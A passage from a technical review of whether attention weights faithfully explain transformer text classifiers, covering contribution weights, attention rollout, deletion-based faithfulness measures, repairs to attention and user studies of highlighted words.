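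Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, worked out how often this matters in BERT. They wrote a head's output as

y = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ),  f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

where αⱼ is the attention weight and f(x) is the vector that the head makes from the hidden state x with its learned matrices. They then compared αⱼ with the length of αⱼf(xⱼ) on 992 Wikipedia passages.

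For the separator token, higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. This fits an earlier guess by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so the head has to place its weight somewhere, and a token with a very short vector adds little to the output. Common words also tended to have short vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector's length was 0.75, while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). So BERT reduces the influence of words like "the" through their vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show.

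For tokens other than separators, classification tokens, commas and full stops, weight and length were nearly uncorrelated (−0.06). The standard deviation of the lengths within a head averaged 22 per cent of their mean, though in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Differences as extreme as the fiftyfold one above must be rare. Correcting for length would usually preserve the order of two ordinary words with weights of 0.6 and 0.1, but it might reverse the order if the weights were 0.12 and 0.10.

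Length leaves out direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply three factors:

cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(vⱼ, o)

Here vⱼ is the token's vector, o is the output of the attention layer, and the cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The contribution weights sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. To the two tokens above, add a third with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 1 that points the other way:

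| Token | Attention weight | Vector | Amount added | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.1 | +5 | +0.50 | 1.92 |
| C | 0.3 | −1 | −0.30 | −1.15 |

The output is 0.26. Token B contributes nearly twice that amount, and token C cancels more than half of B's contribution. An attention heatmap, however, would show mostly token A.

Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. In each layer they ranked the tokens by one measure at a time, set the vectors of the highest or lowest tokens to zero, and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as a model predicts the text less well. Perplexity rose more when they removed the tokens with the highest contribution weights than when they removed those with the highest attention weights. For the lowest-ranked tokens, contribution weights gave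 the smaller rise. Multiplying attention by vector length gave results in between, and adding direction brought the largest improvement.

Cunningham and Cirone also examined attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token of a text receives 71 per cent of the attention on average but accounts for 14 per cent of the contribution. Its vector is short and points slightly away from those of the other tokens, which tend to point in similar directions. The model's predictions got steadily worse as this vector was shrunk to zero, which should have made little difference if the token only absorbed unused attention. They conclude that the sink cancels the faint signal that many tokens with small attention weights would otherwise produce together.

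That finding is in tension with their main test, which protected sinks from removal. Without this protection, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They count this as a failure of attention weights, which rank structural tokens above meaningful ones. But a token matters in at least one sense if deleting it ruins the predictions, and its small contribution weight understates this.

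Text classification raises a further problem, because these models predict the next token rather than a label. Contribution weights also measure only how much each token contributes to the output of an attention layer, and a token can supply most of that output in a direction that doesn't affect the label.

### A classifier simple enough to solve

When a classifier has only one attention layer, the calculation can be carried through to the label. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) studied a classifier with a single attention layer of several heads and a linear output layer. Each value vector depends only on one token and its position. With one head, the output before any threshold is f = Σₜ aₜsₜ, where sₜ is here the result of applying the output layer to token t's value vector.

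They derived the gradient for this classifier exactly. With one head, the gradient with respect to token t's input vector is

∇ₜf = aₜ [ W_Vᵀw + ((sₜ − f)/√d) W_Kᵀq ]

where w holds the output layer's parameters, q is the classification token's query, d is its length, and W_V and W_K produce the values and keys. The first term in the brackets gives the effect of changing what the token contributes at its present weight. The second gives the effect of changing the weight itself, which raises the output if sₜ is above the weighted average f and lowers it if sₜ is below. Since aₜ multiplies both terms, attention and gradients must be related to some extent in such a network, as Jain and Wallace found with their averaging encoder. But everything in the brackets depends on the output layer, which the attention weights do not reflect.

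For LIME they obtained an approximation that holds for long texts without repeated words:

βₜ ≈ (3/2)(aₜsₜ − aₜ°sₜ°)

The circles mark the values at that position when the word is replaced with a placeholder for an unknown word, which is how LIME removes words. If the placeholder pushes towards neither label, LIME ranks words by aₜsₜ, so a word with sₜ = 0 gets a score near zero however large its attention weight. The formula matched LIME's actual output well on film reviews, even for texts of a few dozen tokens and with repeated words.

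In one review, attention ranked "popular" first, but neither LIME nor any gradient method did. All of them marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that the word counted against a positive label. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods give more insight than attention weights alone.

That conclusion follows for bare weights, but the same formulas show that in this network the weights lack only one factor. Multiplying each weight by sₜ breaks the output down exactly, without LIME's random deletions. These results don't automatically carry over to a deep transformer. Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up from layer to layer, and that the link between gradients and attention may not hold there.

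### Why training often favours the right words

If a word's contribution is aₜsₜ, a heatmap of the attention weights aₜ alone is useful only when the large weights fall on words whose polarity score sₜ is far from zero. Sun and Lu examined whether training puts the large weights on such words. Their network has no encoder, so each word has one vector x, one raw attention score x · V/λ and one polarity score s = x · θ. V is the learned query, and λ is a scaling factor, often set to the square root of the vector's number of dimensions.

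They sorted words into positive ones, which appear mainly in positive training texts, negative ones, and neutral ones, which are spread evenly. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, then changes a word's raw score at a rate proportional to

λ(V · θ)π + ‖V‖²ρ + F

Both π and ρ are sums over the word's occurrences in the training texts:

π = Σ yβa,  ρ = Σ yβa(s − S)

For each text, y is +1 or −1 depending on the label, β is the probability the network still gives to the wrong label, a is the word's attention weight, and S is the text's weighted sum of polarity scores. F is the combined influence of words with similar vectors, and is zero or greater for positive and negative words.

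Most texts containing the word "dreadful" are negative, so y is usually −1. The word's polarity score s is also lower than the text's score S, so s − S is negative. The product of y and s − S is therefore positive, and ρ raises the word's raw score. For "wonderful", both factors are positive, so the raw score also rises. For "film", the effects of positive and negative texts cancel. Training therefore tends to raise the attention on words associated with either label, which helps to explain why heatmaps of simple classifiers often look sensible.

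The first term can spoil this, because π is positive for "wonderful" and negative for "dreadful". If λ is very large and V · θ is above zero, this term dominates, and the network learns high raw scores for positive words and low ones for negative words. In "wonderful cast, dreadful script", the heatmap would shade "wonderful" and leave "dreadful" pale. If λ is too small, the polarity scores may not separate the words properly. Whether a heatmap is readable can therefore depend on λ, a setting that few users think about.

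Sun and Lu assume balanced, symmetrical data, though they report that their findings also held on real datasets that break some of the assumptions. Their main derivation covers one layer on top of plain word vectors. In a network with an encoder, training would probably favour hidden states associated with a label in a similar way, which agrees with Wen and colleagues' measurements. But those hidden states would not necessarily be at the positions of the words the evidence came from.

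### Following attention through the layers

Deep transformers need some way to trace a weight in the last layer back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, the method that Neely and colleagues later used for DistilBERT. To allow for the earlier vector that each layer adds to the output of attention, rollout averages the layer's table of weights W with the identity matrix I, which stands for every position keeping its own content. It then multiplies the tables of all L layers:

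Aₗ = ½Wₗ + ½I,  rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Suppose that in the first of two layers "film" puts a weight of 0.8 on "dreadful" and 0.2 on itself. After averaging, its new vector counts as 0.4 "dreadful" and 0.6 "film". The classification token puts all its weight on itself in the first layer and all of it on "film" in the second. A heatmap of the last layer would show only "film". Rollout also includes "dreadful", giving 0.5 to the classification token, 0.3 to "film" and 0.2 to "dreadful".

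Rollout is simple because it makes strong assumptions. It counts attention and the earlier vector as equal halves in every layer, whatever their actual sizes. It assumes that information mixes in proportion to the attention weights, although Kobayashi and colleagues showed that vector lengths alter those proportions. In the version that Abnar and Zuidema tested, it averages all the heads, and it leaves out the effect of each layer's feed-forward part on the mixture. It never uses the output layer, so its result has no sign and is the same for every label.

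The first test of rollout used a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Last-layer attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each word, and rollout raised this to 0.71. For a DistilBERT sentiment classifier tested on 100 sentences, rollout raised the correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input word to the classification token. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that these flows, unlike raw weights, are Shapley values. However, they give each word's share of the flow through the network of attention weights, not its share of the classifier's output.

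## Deletion tests on transformer classifiers and attempts to make attention more faithful

A deletion test removes the words that a heatmap highlights and runs the classifier again to check whether its output depends on them. Serrano and Smith removed hidden states instead, which tests only the layers after the encoder. Removing words also tests the encoder, which performs most of a transformer's computation.

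### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures for such tests. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label for text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

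High comprehensiveness means that the classifier loses confidence without the highlighted words. Low sufficiency means that those words alone nearly preserve its confidence.

The simple classifier from the first section gave "Dreadful little film" a probability of 0.982 of being negative. Two heatmaps, each highlighting one word, would score as follows:

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
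|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.500 | 0.993 | 0.482 | −0.011 |
| film | 0.988 | 0.500 | −0.006 | 0.482 |

The first heatmap does well on both measures and the second does badly on both. The two measures can disagree on other texts. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for the classifier to predict the label, highlighting only "dreadful" gives good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness.

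Most explanation methods score every word, so someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results. Both measures remain in use. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies them to legal texts, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) to six language models.

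Deletion scores depend on the classifier as well as on the heatmap. Suppose one classifier relies on a single word and another relies equally on ten. Deleting the top word removes all the evidence in the first case and a tenth of it in the second, even if both heatmaps are perfect. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows this with small artificial models and concludes that raw scores can mislead. One can still compare heatmaps of the same classifier, but comparing them across classifiers requires rescaling the scores to the range each classifier allows.

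### Texts unlike the training data

A review with half its words deleted is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's confidence may drop even if the deleted words carried little evidence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a different version of this objection. They argue that, for a given trained classifier, removing the words clearly caused the drop, but the drop is hard to interpret. People expect an importance score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. But the classifier did not learn from its data how to treat texts with words removed, so its response to them depends partly on accidents such as the random seed.

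Their example is a BERT model trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. A word's importance is the drop in the predicted probability when the word is replaced with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word. A lone mask token never occurs in the training data, so the model's prediction for it can vary between training runs. Suppose two runs both produce models that give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first model gives the mask token 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90, the importance of "wonderful" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

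The method of removing words also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words from SST-2 and SNLI texts in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask token or stopped the model from attending to them. Replacing the word vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did. Cutting the words out, as ERASER does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention to them did.

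Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training text with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and made the models far less sensitive to missing words. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, it also lowered comprehensiveness from 0.52 to 0.36 for LIME and from 0.17 to 0.12 for integrated gradients.

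So the size of a score means little by itself. The ranking of the methods was more stable. LIME beat integrated gradients on both measures, with both kinds of training, on all five datasets in the main results. Hase and colleagues did not test attention weights, so their study doesn't show whether the ranking of attention would be stable too.

Part of the lead that deletion-based methods have over attention also comes from a bias in the test itself. LIME and SHAP derive their scores from the classifier's outputs on texts with words removed, which is close to what the test measures. Hase and colleagues searched directly for the sets of words that score best on the test. Their search improved on LIME's sufficiency by up to 12.9 points, and even trying random sets of words beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

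### Where raw attention ranks

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* compares these methods on BERT models fine-tuned for SST-2, IMDb and AG News, replacing deleted tokens with the mask token. In this table, raw attention means the weights in the classification token's row, averaged over all layers and heads. Grad-SAM multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, ignoring negative gradients, and sums the results over all rows. The next method does the same for the classification token's row only. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

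| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| Raw attention | 0.134 / 0.221 | 0.133 / 0.237 | 0.087 / 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 / 0.191 | 0.115 / 0.229 | 0.086 / 0.201 |
| Attention × gradient, one row | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |

Raw attention does much better than a random order, so the weights carry information about which words matter. But it does worse than SHAP and one-row attention × gradient on every dataset and both measures. A third measure also puts raw attention between random order and SHAP. When only the top 20 per cent of tokens in each IMDb review were left unmasked, agreement with BERT's original predictions (measured by F1) was 0.570 for random tokens, 0.752 for raw attention and 0.859 for SHAP.

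The paper objects that all three measures use only the model's output, whereas attention weights describe how tokens exchange information inside the network, and no accepted measure of that exchange exists. This is a reason to study attention for other purposes, but it does not help someone who wants to know which words produced a label.

DeYoung and colleagues had earlier found similar results with an LSTM and an attention layer on top of BERT. On FEVER, where the model checks claims against a source text, comprehensiveness was 0.037 for attention, 0.059 for gradients, 0.212 for LIME and 0.034 for a random order. Attention scored lower than both other methods on all seven datasets (two of them with an LSTM on plain word vectors, because the texts were too long for BERT). Yet on five of the seven, attention agreed best with the evidence that people had marked, so a developer who judged the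 heatmaps by eye would often have picked the least faithful one.

The order of the other methods is less settled. LIME did best in ERASER, while *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020) found gradient-based methods best across three tasks and three network designs.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared attention rollout, integrated gradients and SHAP on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. Rollout often highlighted the classification token, punctuation and common function words, while integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful". Kancharla judged the heatmaps by inspection and did not run a deletion test, so the comparison is mainly evidence about plausibility.

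### Multiplying attention by its gradient

The simplest way to make attention more faithful is to multiply each weight by the (positive) gradient of the label's score. The table shows the effect of this change, because raw attention and one-row attention × gradient use the same row of the same BERT models and differ only in this multiplication. It raised comprehensiveness by about two-thirds on SST-2 and AG News and by about three-quarters on IMDb. The gradient adds some of the information missing from the weight alone, since it reflects the vector that the weight multiplies and the label in question.

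The 2025 paper describes its method as an application of Shapley values, which credit each word with what it adds to groups of other words. SHAP also uses Shapley values, but its value for a group is the classifier's output on those words, which requires many runs of the classifier. The 2025 method calculates group values from attention × gradient scores, which require one forward and one backward pass.

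In the best version, a group's value is the sum of its words' scores in the classification token's row. A word then adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is its original score, as the paper acknowledges up to a scaling factor. Another version values a group by the attention × gradient scores between its members, so the amount a word adds depends on which other words are in the group. Its comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.166, 0.125 and 0.102 on the three datasets. The gain over raw attention therefore comes from the gradient, with little contribution from game theory.

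Attention is convenient mainly because the explanation is available as soon as the model makes its prediction. Computing a gradient removes that advantage, so one could ask, as Bastings and Filippova did in another form, why not use the gradient with respect to the input words. The comparison does not include that method, so it cannot answer the question.

The same paper uses attention in a method that explains models through concepts, such as "striped" for pictures of zebras. The method trains a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of examples of the concept from those of other examples, and uses the direction that separates them to represent the concept. For each token, it then measures how much the score for "zebra" would rise if the token's hidden state moved in that direction, and multiplies the result by the classification token's attention to that token. It averages these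 products over the tokens in each picture. The final score is the share of zebra pictures for which this average is positive.

The method adds attention because, in deeper layers, information about a concept spreads over all the tokens while attention concentrates on a few. Weighting by attention is meant to pick out the tokens that still matter to the prediction. The experiments covered only an image classifier. The results differed from those of the original method, and there was no way to tell which were more accurate. A version for text would need example texts for each concept, and it would still describe a class in general, whereas the dispute about heatmaps concerns single predictions.

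### Giving each word its own scale

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, changed the classifier itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a learned number that does not depend on context, and inserted it into the weighted sum:

h = Σₜ aₜgₜhₜ

In the simplest version, the network learns one multiplier for each word, multiplies the word's embedding by it, and sums the entries to get gₜ. The idea comes from bag-of-words classifiers, which give every word a single weight and are easy to interpret. If gₜ carries some of the evidence about the word itself, the attention layer should depend less on information the encoder has mixed in from other words.

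Five encoders were tested on five datasets by deleting words in ranked order until the predicted label changed. The table gives the average share of tokens deleted, so lower is better. "Scaled" refers to networks with the extra factor gₜ.

| Encoder | Attention | Attention × gradient | Attention, scaled | Attention × gradient, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
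| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Word by word | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

For an ordinary BERT classifier, more than half the text had to be deleted in order of attention to change the prediction. The gradient alone helped BERT least. These models have one attention layer on top of BERT's final hidden states, so the gradient corrects for the vectors at each position but can't undo the mixing between positions in BERT's earlier layers. Adding the scale reduced the fraction deleted to 0.29 and lowered F1 by at most 0.02.

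Scaling improved the bare heatmap much less. When only the top word was deleted, it even made the attention ranking slightly worse. With additive attention, the label changed in 7.3 per cent of texts, compared with 8.4 per cent without scaling. This may be because the output now depends on gₜ as well as aₜ and the hidden state, so a heatmap of aₜ leaves out two factors instead of one. The gradient with respect to aₜ includes gₜ, so the benefit appears mainly in the last column.

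Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their method beat leave-one-out, input × gradient and integrated gradients in 40 of 50 comparisons. For BERT on IMDb with additive attention, it needed to delete 7 per cent of the tokens to change the label, against 23 per cent for leave-one-out and 43 per cent for integrated gradients. But attention × gradient was applied to the scaled classifiers, and the rival methods to the ordinary ones. A classifier that relies on fewer words changes its label after fewer deletions under any good ranking. In most cases the rival methods needed fewer deletions on the scaled classifiers than on the ordinary ones, so part of the gain comes from the classifier. The gain could still be useful to a developer who is free to train a new classifier, but it is weaker evidence that attention explains better than gradients do.

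### Keeping hidden states apart

Two other repairs try to stop the encoder from copying the same signal into every hidden state. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how alike the hidden states in a text are by averaging the cosine between each one and their mean:

conicity = (1/T) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

A conicity of 1 means that all the vectors point the same way, so any set of attention weights produces a weighted sum in that direction. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs and from 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

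Mohankumar and colleagues added a conicity penalty to the training loss. In a second design, they subtracted from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. With the penalty, conicity on IMDb fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy fell from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the outputs considerably, and deleting hidden states in order of attention changed the label sooner.

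Attention also moved to more useful positions. On Yelp, punctuation makes up 11 per cent of the tokens but received 28.6 per cent of the attention in the ordinary network and 3.1 per cent after the change. The Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on the sentence pairs of SNLI. Mohankumar and colleagues also used a second network to extract from each text a few words that were enough for the classifier to find the right label. On IMDb, the share of attention on these words rose from 0.47 to 0.76.

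The penalty makes hidden states differ from one another, but it does not require each to represent its own word. In "Dreadful little film", the hidden state at "film" could hold the signal from "dreadful" and still be quite different from the other two. The closer agreement with gradients suggests that this usually did not happen.

Tutek and Šnajder addressed that gap by penalizing the distance between each hidden state and the embedding eₜ of its own word:

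(δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. To see the effect, they calculated the probability that the network would give the correct label if a single position had all the attention. In an ordinary BiLSTM on AG News, the average over positions was 0.887, so almost any position was enough to classify the article. With the penalty it was 0.615, much closer to the neutral value of 0.5. Most words had become nearly irrelevant, as one would expect of most words in a news article.

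With the penalty, the network depended more on its attention weights. On IMDb, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the ordinary network and by 43.3 points in the penalized one, while the penalty lowered F1 with the original weights only from 88.3 to 87.1. Simply attaching each word's embedding to its hidden state barely changed the effect of shuffling on IMDb (a drop of 14.0 points), presumably because the network could still use the mixed hidden state.

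Tutek and Šnajder call their method "by no means foolproof", and they did not delete words to check whether the largest weights fall on the most important ones. The effect was also weaker with more layers. With three LSTM layers, shuffling lowered the score on IMDb by 21.3 points. Neither they nor Mohankumar and colleagues tested a transformer. Keeping BERT's final hidden states close to single words would work against the mixing that Hassid and colleagues found useful, so it might lower accuracy more in BERT than in LSTMs.

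### Choosing a heatmap for each text

A transformer's attention scores can be turned into many different heatmaps, and the best one may vary from text to text. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) generates candidates by varying how heads, layers and matrix operations are combined, then selects the one with the highest faithfulness score for each text. This leaves the classifier unchanged and avoids arbitrarily averaging all the heads.

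Selecting the best of many candidates by a faithfulness measure is only as reliable as the measure. The selected candidate will score well on that measure partly by luck, so a fair test needs a different one. Mylonas and colleagues propose a new measure for transformers and support it by showing that it correlates strongly with agreement between heatmaps and human rationales. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, this correlation is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

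### Training a second network to read attention

In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trains a small network called ExpNet to combine BERT's attention weights, instead of using fixed rules, and leaves BERT unchanged. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer: the classification token's attention to that token and the token's attention to the classification token, in each of the 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these numbers into a probability that the token is important.

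ExpNet's training targets are rationales. People marked the rationales for HateXplain, a set of offensive social media posts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked most of those for SST-2 and for CoLA, a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. People annotated the test texts for all three datasets. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two datasets at a time and tested it on the third. The figures are F1 scores for agreement with human rationales.

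| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best other method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet scored highest on every dataset, including tasks it was not trained on. Attention patterns in the last layer therefore carry information about which words people find relevant, and some of it transfers between tasks.

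ExpNet's margin over the other methods is harder to interpret. On CoLA, random highlighting beat every method except ExpNet, and this suggests a problem with the comparison. Mihaila let ExpNet choose how many tokens to highlight but made each rival method highlight a fixed number. On CoLA that number was 15, and many CoLA sentences have 15 tokens or fewer. On a measure that depends only on the ranking of the tokens, ExpNet came first on SST-2 but slightly behind some gradient-based methods on the other two datasets.

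ExpNet is a separate network, trained after BERT and for a different purpose, that turns the attention weights BERT computes during prediction into an explanation. It is therefore not self-explaining in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's sense. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about a second network that learns to produce justifications people like. ExpNet resembles that network but has less freedom, because its input is only the attention weights, not the words.

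ExpNet's targets measure plausibility. Suppose one classifier labels "a dreadful film by Smith" negative because of "dreadful" and another because of "Smith". An annotator would mark "dreadful" for both, so training rewards ExpNet for highlighting "dreadful" in both cases. The better ExpNet learned this, the more it would hide the second classifier's fault. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had labelled correctly, but developers most need explanations of its errors.

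Mihaila defends the choice of human rationales by arguing that deletion tests produce unnatural texts, that other parts of the network can compensate for a missing word, and that there is no known correct answer to check against. These faults are real, but agreement with annotators does not measure faithfulness. Mihaila acknowledges this in the paper's limitations, which describe the output as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns". A deletion test on the same BERT models would at least have shown whether the words that ExpNet highlights affect the prediction.

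## What people understand from highlighted attention weights

A deletion test shows whether a classifier depends on the highlighted words, but not whether people can understand and use the heatmap. User studies of heatmaps measure whether people like the highlights, whether the highlights match the words people would have picked themselves, or whether the highlights help people predict what the classifier will do and notice when it is wrong. Papers often conflate these three outcomes. Debugging a classifier requires the third, which few studies have measured with attention weights.

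### Medical experts rating highlighted abstracts

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked whether people who classify documents as part of their work find the highlights helpful. They built their test into Epistemonikos, a platform that doctors use to find medical evidence. XLNet, a transformer, sorted abstracts into systematic reviews, broad syntheses, randomised trials, non-randomised trials and papers to exclude. It reached an average F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for BERT. Each word's importance was its attention weight in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

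Five medical experts from different specialties classified 200 abstracts each. They saw each abstract in one of four formats, along with XLNet's predicted category. One format was plain text, and the other three showed each word's weight by the darkness of its background, the darkness of its letters, or the length of a bar beneath it. After each abstract, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words had been and how helpful the model's predicted probability had been.

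Participants did not find the highlighted words very helpful, and their ratings clearly differed by format. For systematic reviews, the mean rating was 2.58 with coloured backgrounds and 1.75 with bars. For randomised trials, it was 2.34 with darker letters and 1.62 with bars. Bars did worst, although a common principle of visualization favours them because people judge lengths more precisely than shades. Participants gave the stated probability a mean rating above 4 for every type of document, whatever the format.

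The experts also filled in a standard workload questionnaire. Coloured backgrounds had the lowest score for mental demand (37.2, compared with 46.1 for plain text and 48.5 for bars). Plain text had the lowest score for frustration (27.8, compared with 30.3 for backgrounds and 49.4 for bars), perhaps because the experts already knew the plain-text version of the platform. These differences are uncertain, since the standard deviations were between 16 and 31 points. The thousand helpfulness ratings also come from only five people, so one expert who strongly disliked the bars could have lowered the bars' average rating considerably.

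The ratings may have been low because the weights fell on unhelpful words, or because experts do not need help to recognise a randomised trial. Testing random highlights, or highlights from LIME, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. Carvallo and colleagues also did not measure whether the highlights helped anyone to catch a mistake. If the abstracts resembled the test data, each expert would have seen only about six mistakes in 200.

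The format people prefer is not necessarily the one they read most accurately. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that a word's length distorts how much importance people read from its highlighting, and that bar charts remove this distortion. People's readings also drifted as they saw more examples, and correcting the colours reduced this drift. A developer may therefore have to choose between a display people like and one they read accurately.

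### Do the highlights match what people would choose?

To compare attention with human judgement, researchers need a record of what people consider important. Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016), in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*, collected one for 100 audiobook reviews with 1,662 sentences. Crowd workers saw a review with one sentence highlighted and the reviewer's star rating for the story, the narrator's performance or the book overall. They judged how well the sentence explained that rating, choosing one of five answers from "not at all" to "very well". At least four workers who had passed control questions judged each sentence, and the majority answer counted as correct.

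The model gave each sentence a softmax weight and was trained on 50,000 other reviews that had star ratings but no marked sentences. On the sentences where workers agreed most, its answer matched theirs exactly more than 60 per cent of the time for performance, 33 per cent for story and 26 per cent for the overall rating, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Counting neighbouring answers as matches raised the figures to 71, 43 and 52 per cent. But workers agreed this closely on only 4 to 12 per cent of the sentences, depending on the aspect.

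Pappas and Popescu-Belis also replaced one worker's answer per sentence with the model's and checked whether the answers became more or less spread out. By this second measure, the model was more reliable than the least reliable workers for story and overall rating, but not for performance, where it had matched people best on the first measure. People agreed so closely about performance that even a fairly accurate model's answers stood out. How human-like attention appears therefore depends on how much people agree with each other.

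Other researchers have recorded eye movements instead of asking people to mark words. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) compared attention with readers' eye movements for sentiment classification. With a window of four words, the words given attention by the model and those looked at by readers overlapped by about 50 per cent on one collection of texts and 40 per cent on another. Both figures were higher than for random weights.

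*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) tracked the eyes of 23 people who read film plots and answered questions about them. LSTM and convolutional models performed better the more their attention resembled the readers'. XLNet performed best, but its performance showed no such relationship. So a model can do well without attending to what people look at. Eye movements are also an imperfect guide to people's reasons for an answer, since people look longer at words that are hard to read.

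Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, tested whether highlights help people label a text. A hundred employees of one consulting firm each labelled 100 texts, either film reviews by sentiment or films by genre. The highlights came from DistilBERT's last-layer attention, LIME, SHAP or a random generator. For sentiment, people took an average of 10.5 seconds and were 96.1 per cent accurate with attention highlights, compared with 11.2 seconds and 95.2 per cent with random ones. Attention saved 1.4 seconds in one genre task, but in the other, people were slower with it than with any of the other three. Overall, attention did about as well as LIME and SHAP.

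However, Bhan and colleagues showed people only texts that DistilBERT had classified correctly, so words that supported its label also supported the right answer. On a misclassified text, highlights that lead people quickly to the classifier's label would give them the wrong answer.

### Why a match is not evidence of faithfulness

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to find notes about pneumonia, and most of the pneumonia patients in its training data stayed on Ward 7. The classifier learns to rely on the ward's name. A doctor who marks the evidence in a note would choose "fever" and "cough". Compare two heatmaps, one that faithfully shows what the classifier relied on and one that shades medical symptoms whatever the classifier does:

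| The classifier relies on | Faithful heatmap shades | Symptom heatmap shades |
|---|---|---|
| fever, cough | fever, cough (matches the doctor) | fever, cough (matches the doctor) |
| Ward 7 | Ward 7 (does not match) | fever, cough (matches the doctor) |

If researchers score the heatmaps by agreement with the doctor, the symptom heatmap scores higher because it matches in both rows, but it can never reveal the fault. The faithful heatmap loses points for its absurd highlight on "Ward 7", even though that highlight would show the hospital that its classifier needs repair. A network trained to put its attention where people put their marks could also score well without showing what its predictions rely on.

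If a classifier is already known to work as people do, a faithful heatmap should overlap with people's marks more than a random one does. An accurate classifier probably uses many of the words that people use, but whether it works as they do is what a developer is trying to find out, and the second row of the table shows what happens when it doesn't. Agreement with people's marks and faithfulness also differ in practice. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests, attention often agreed best with people's marks but did poorly on deletion.

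### Guessing the classifier's answer

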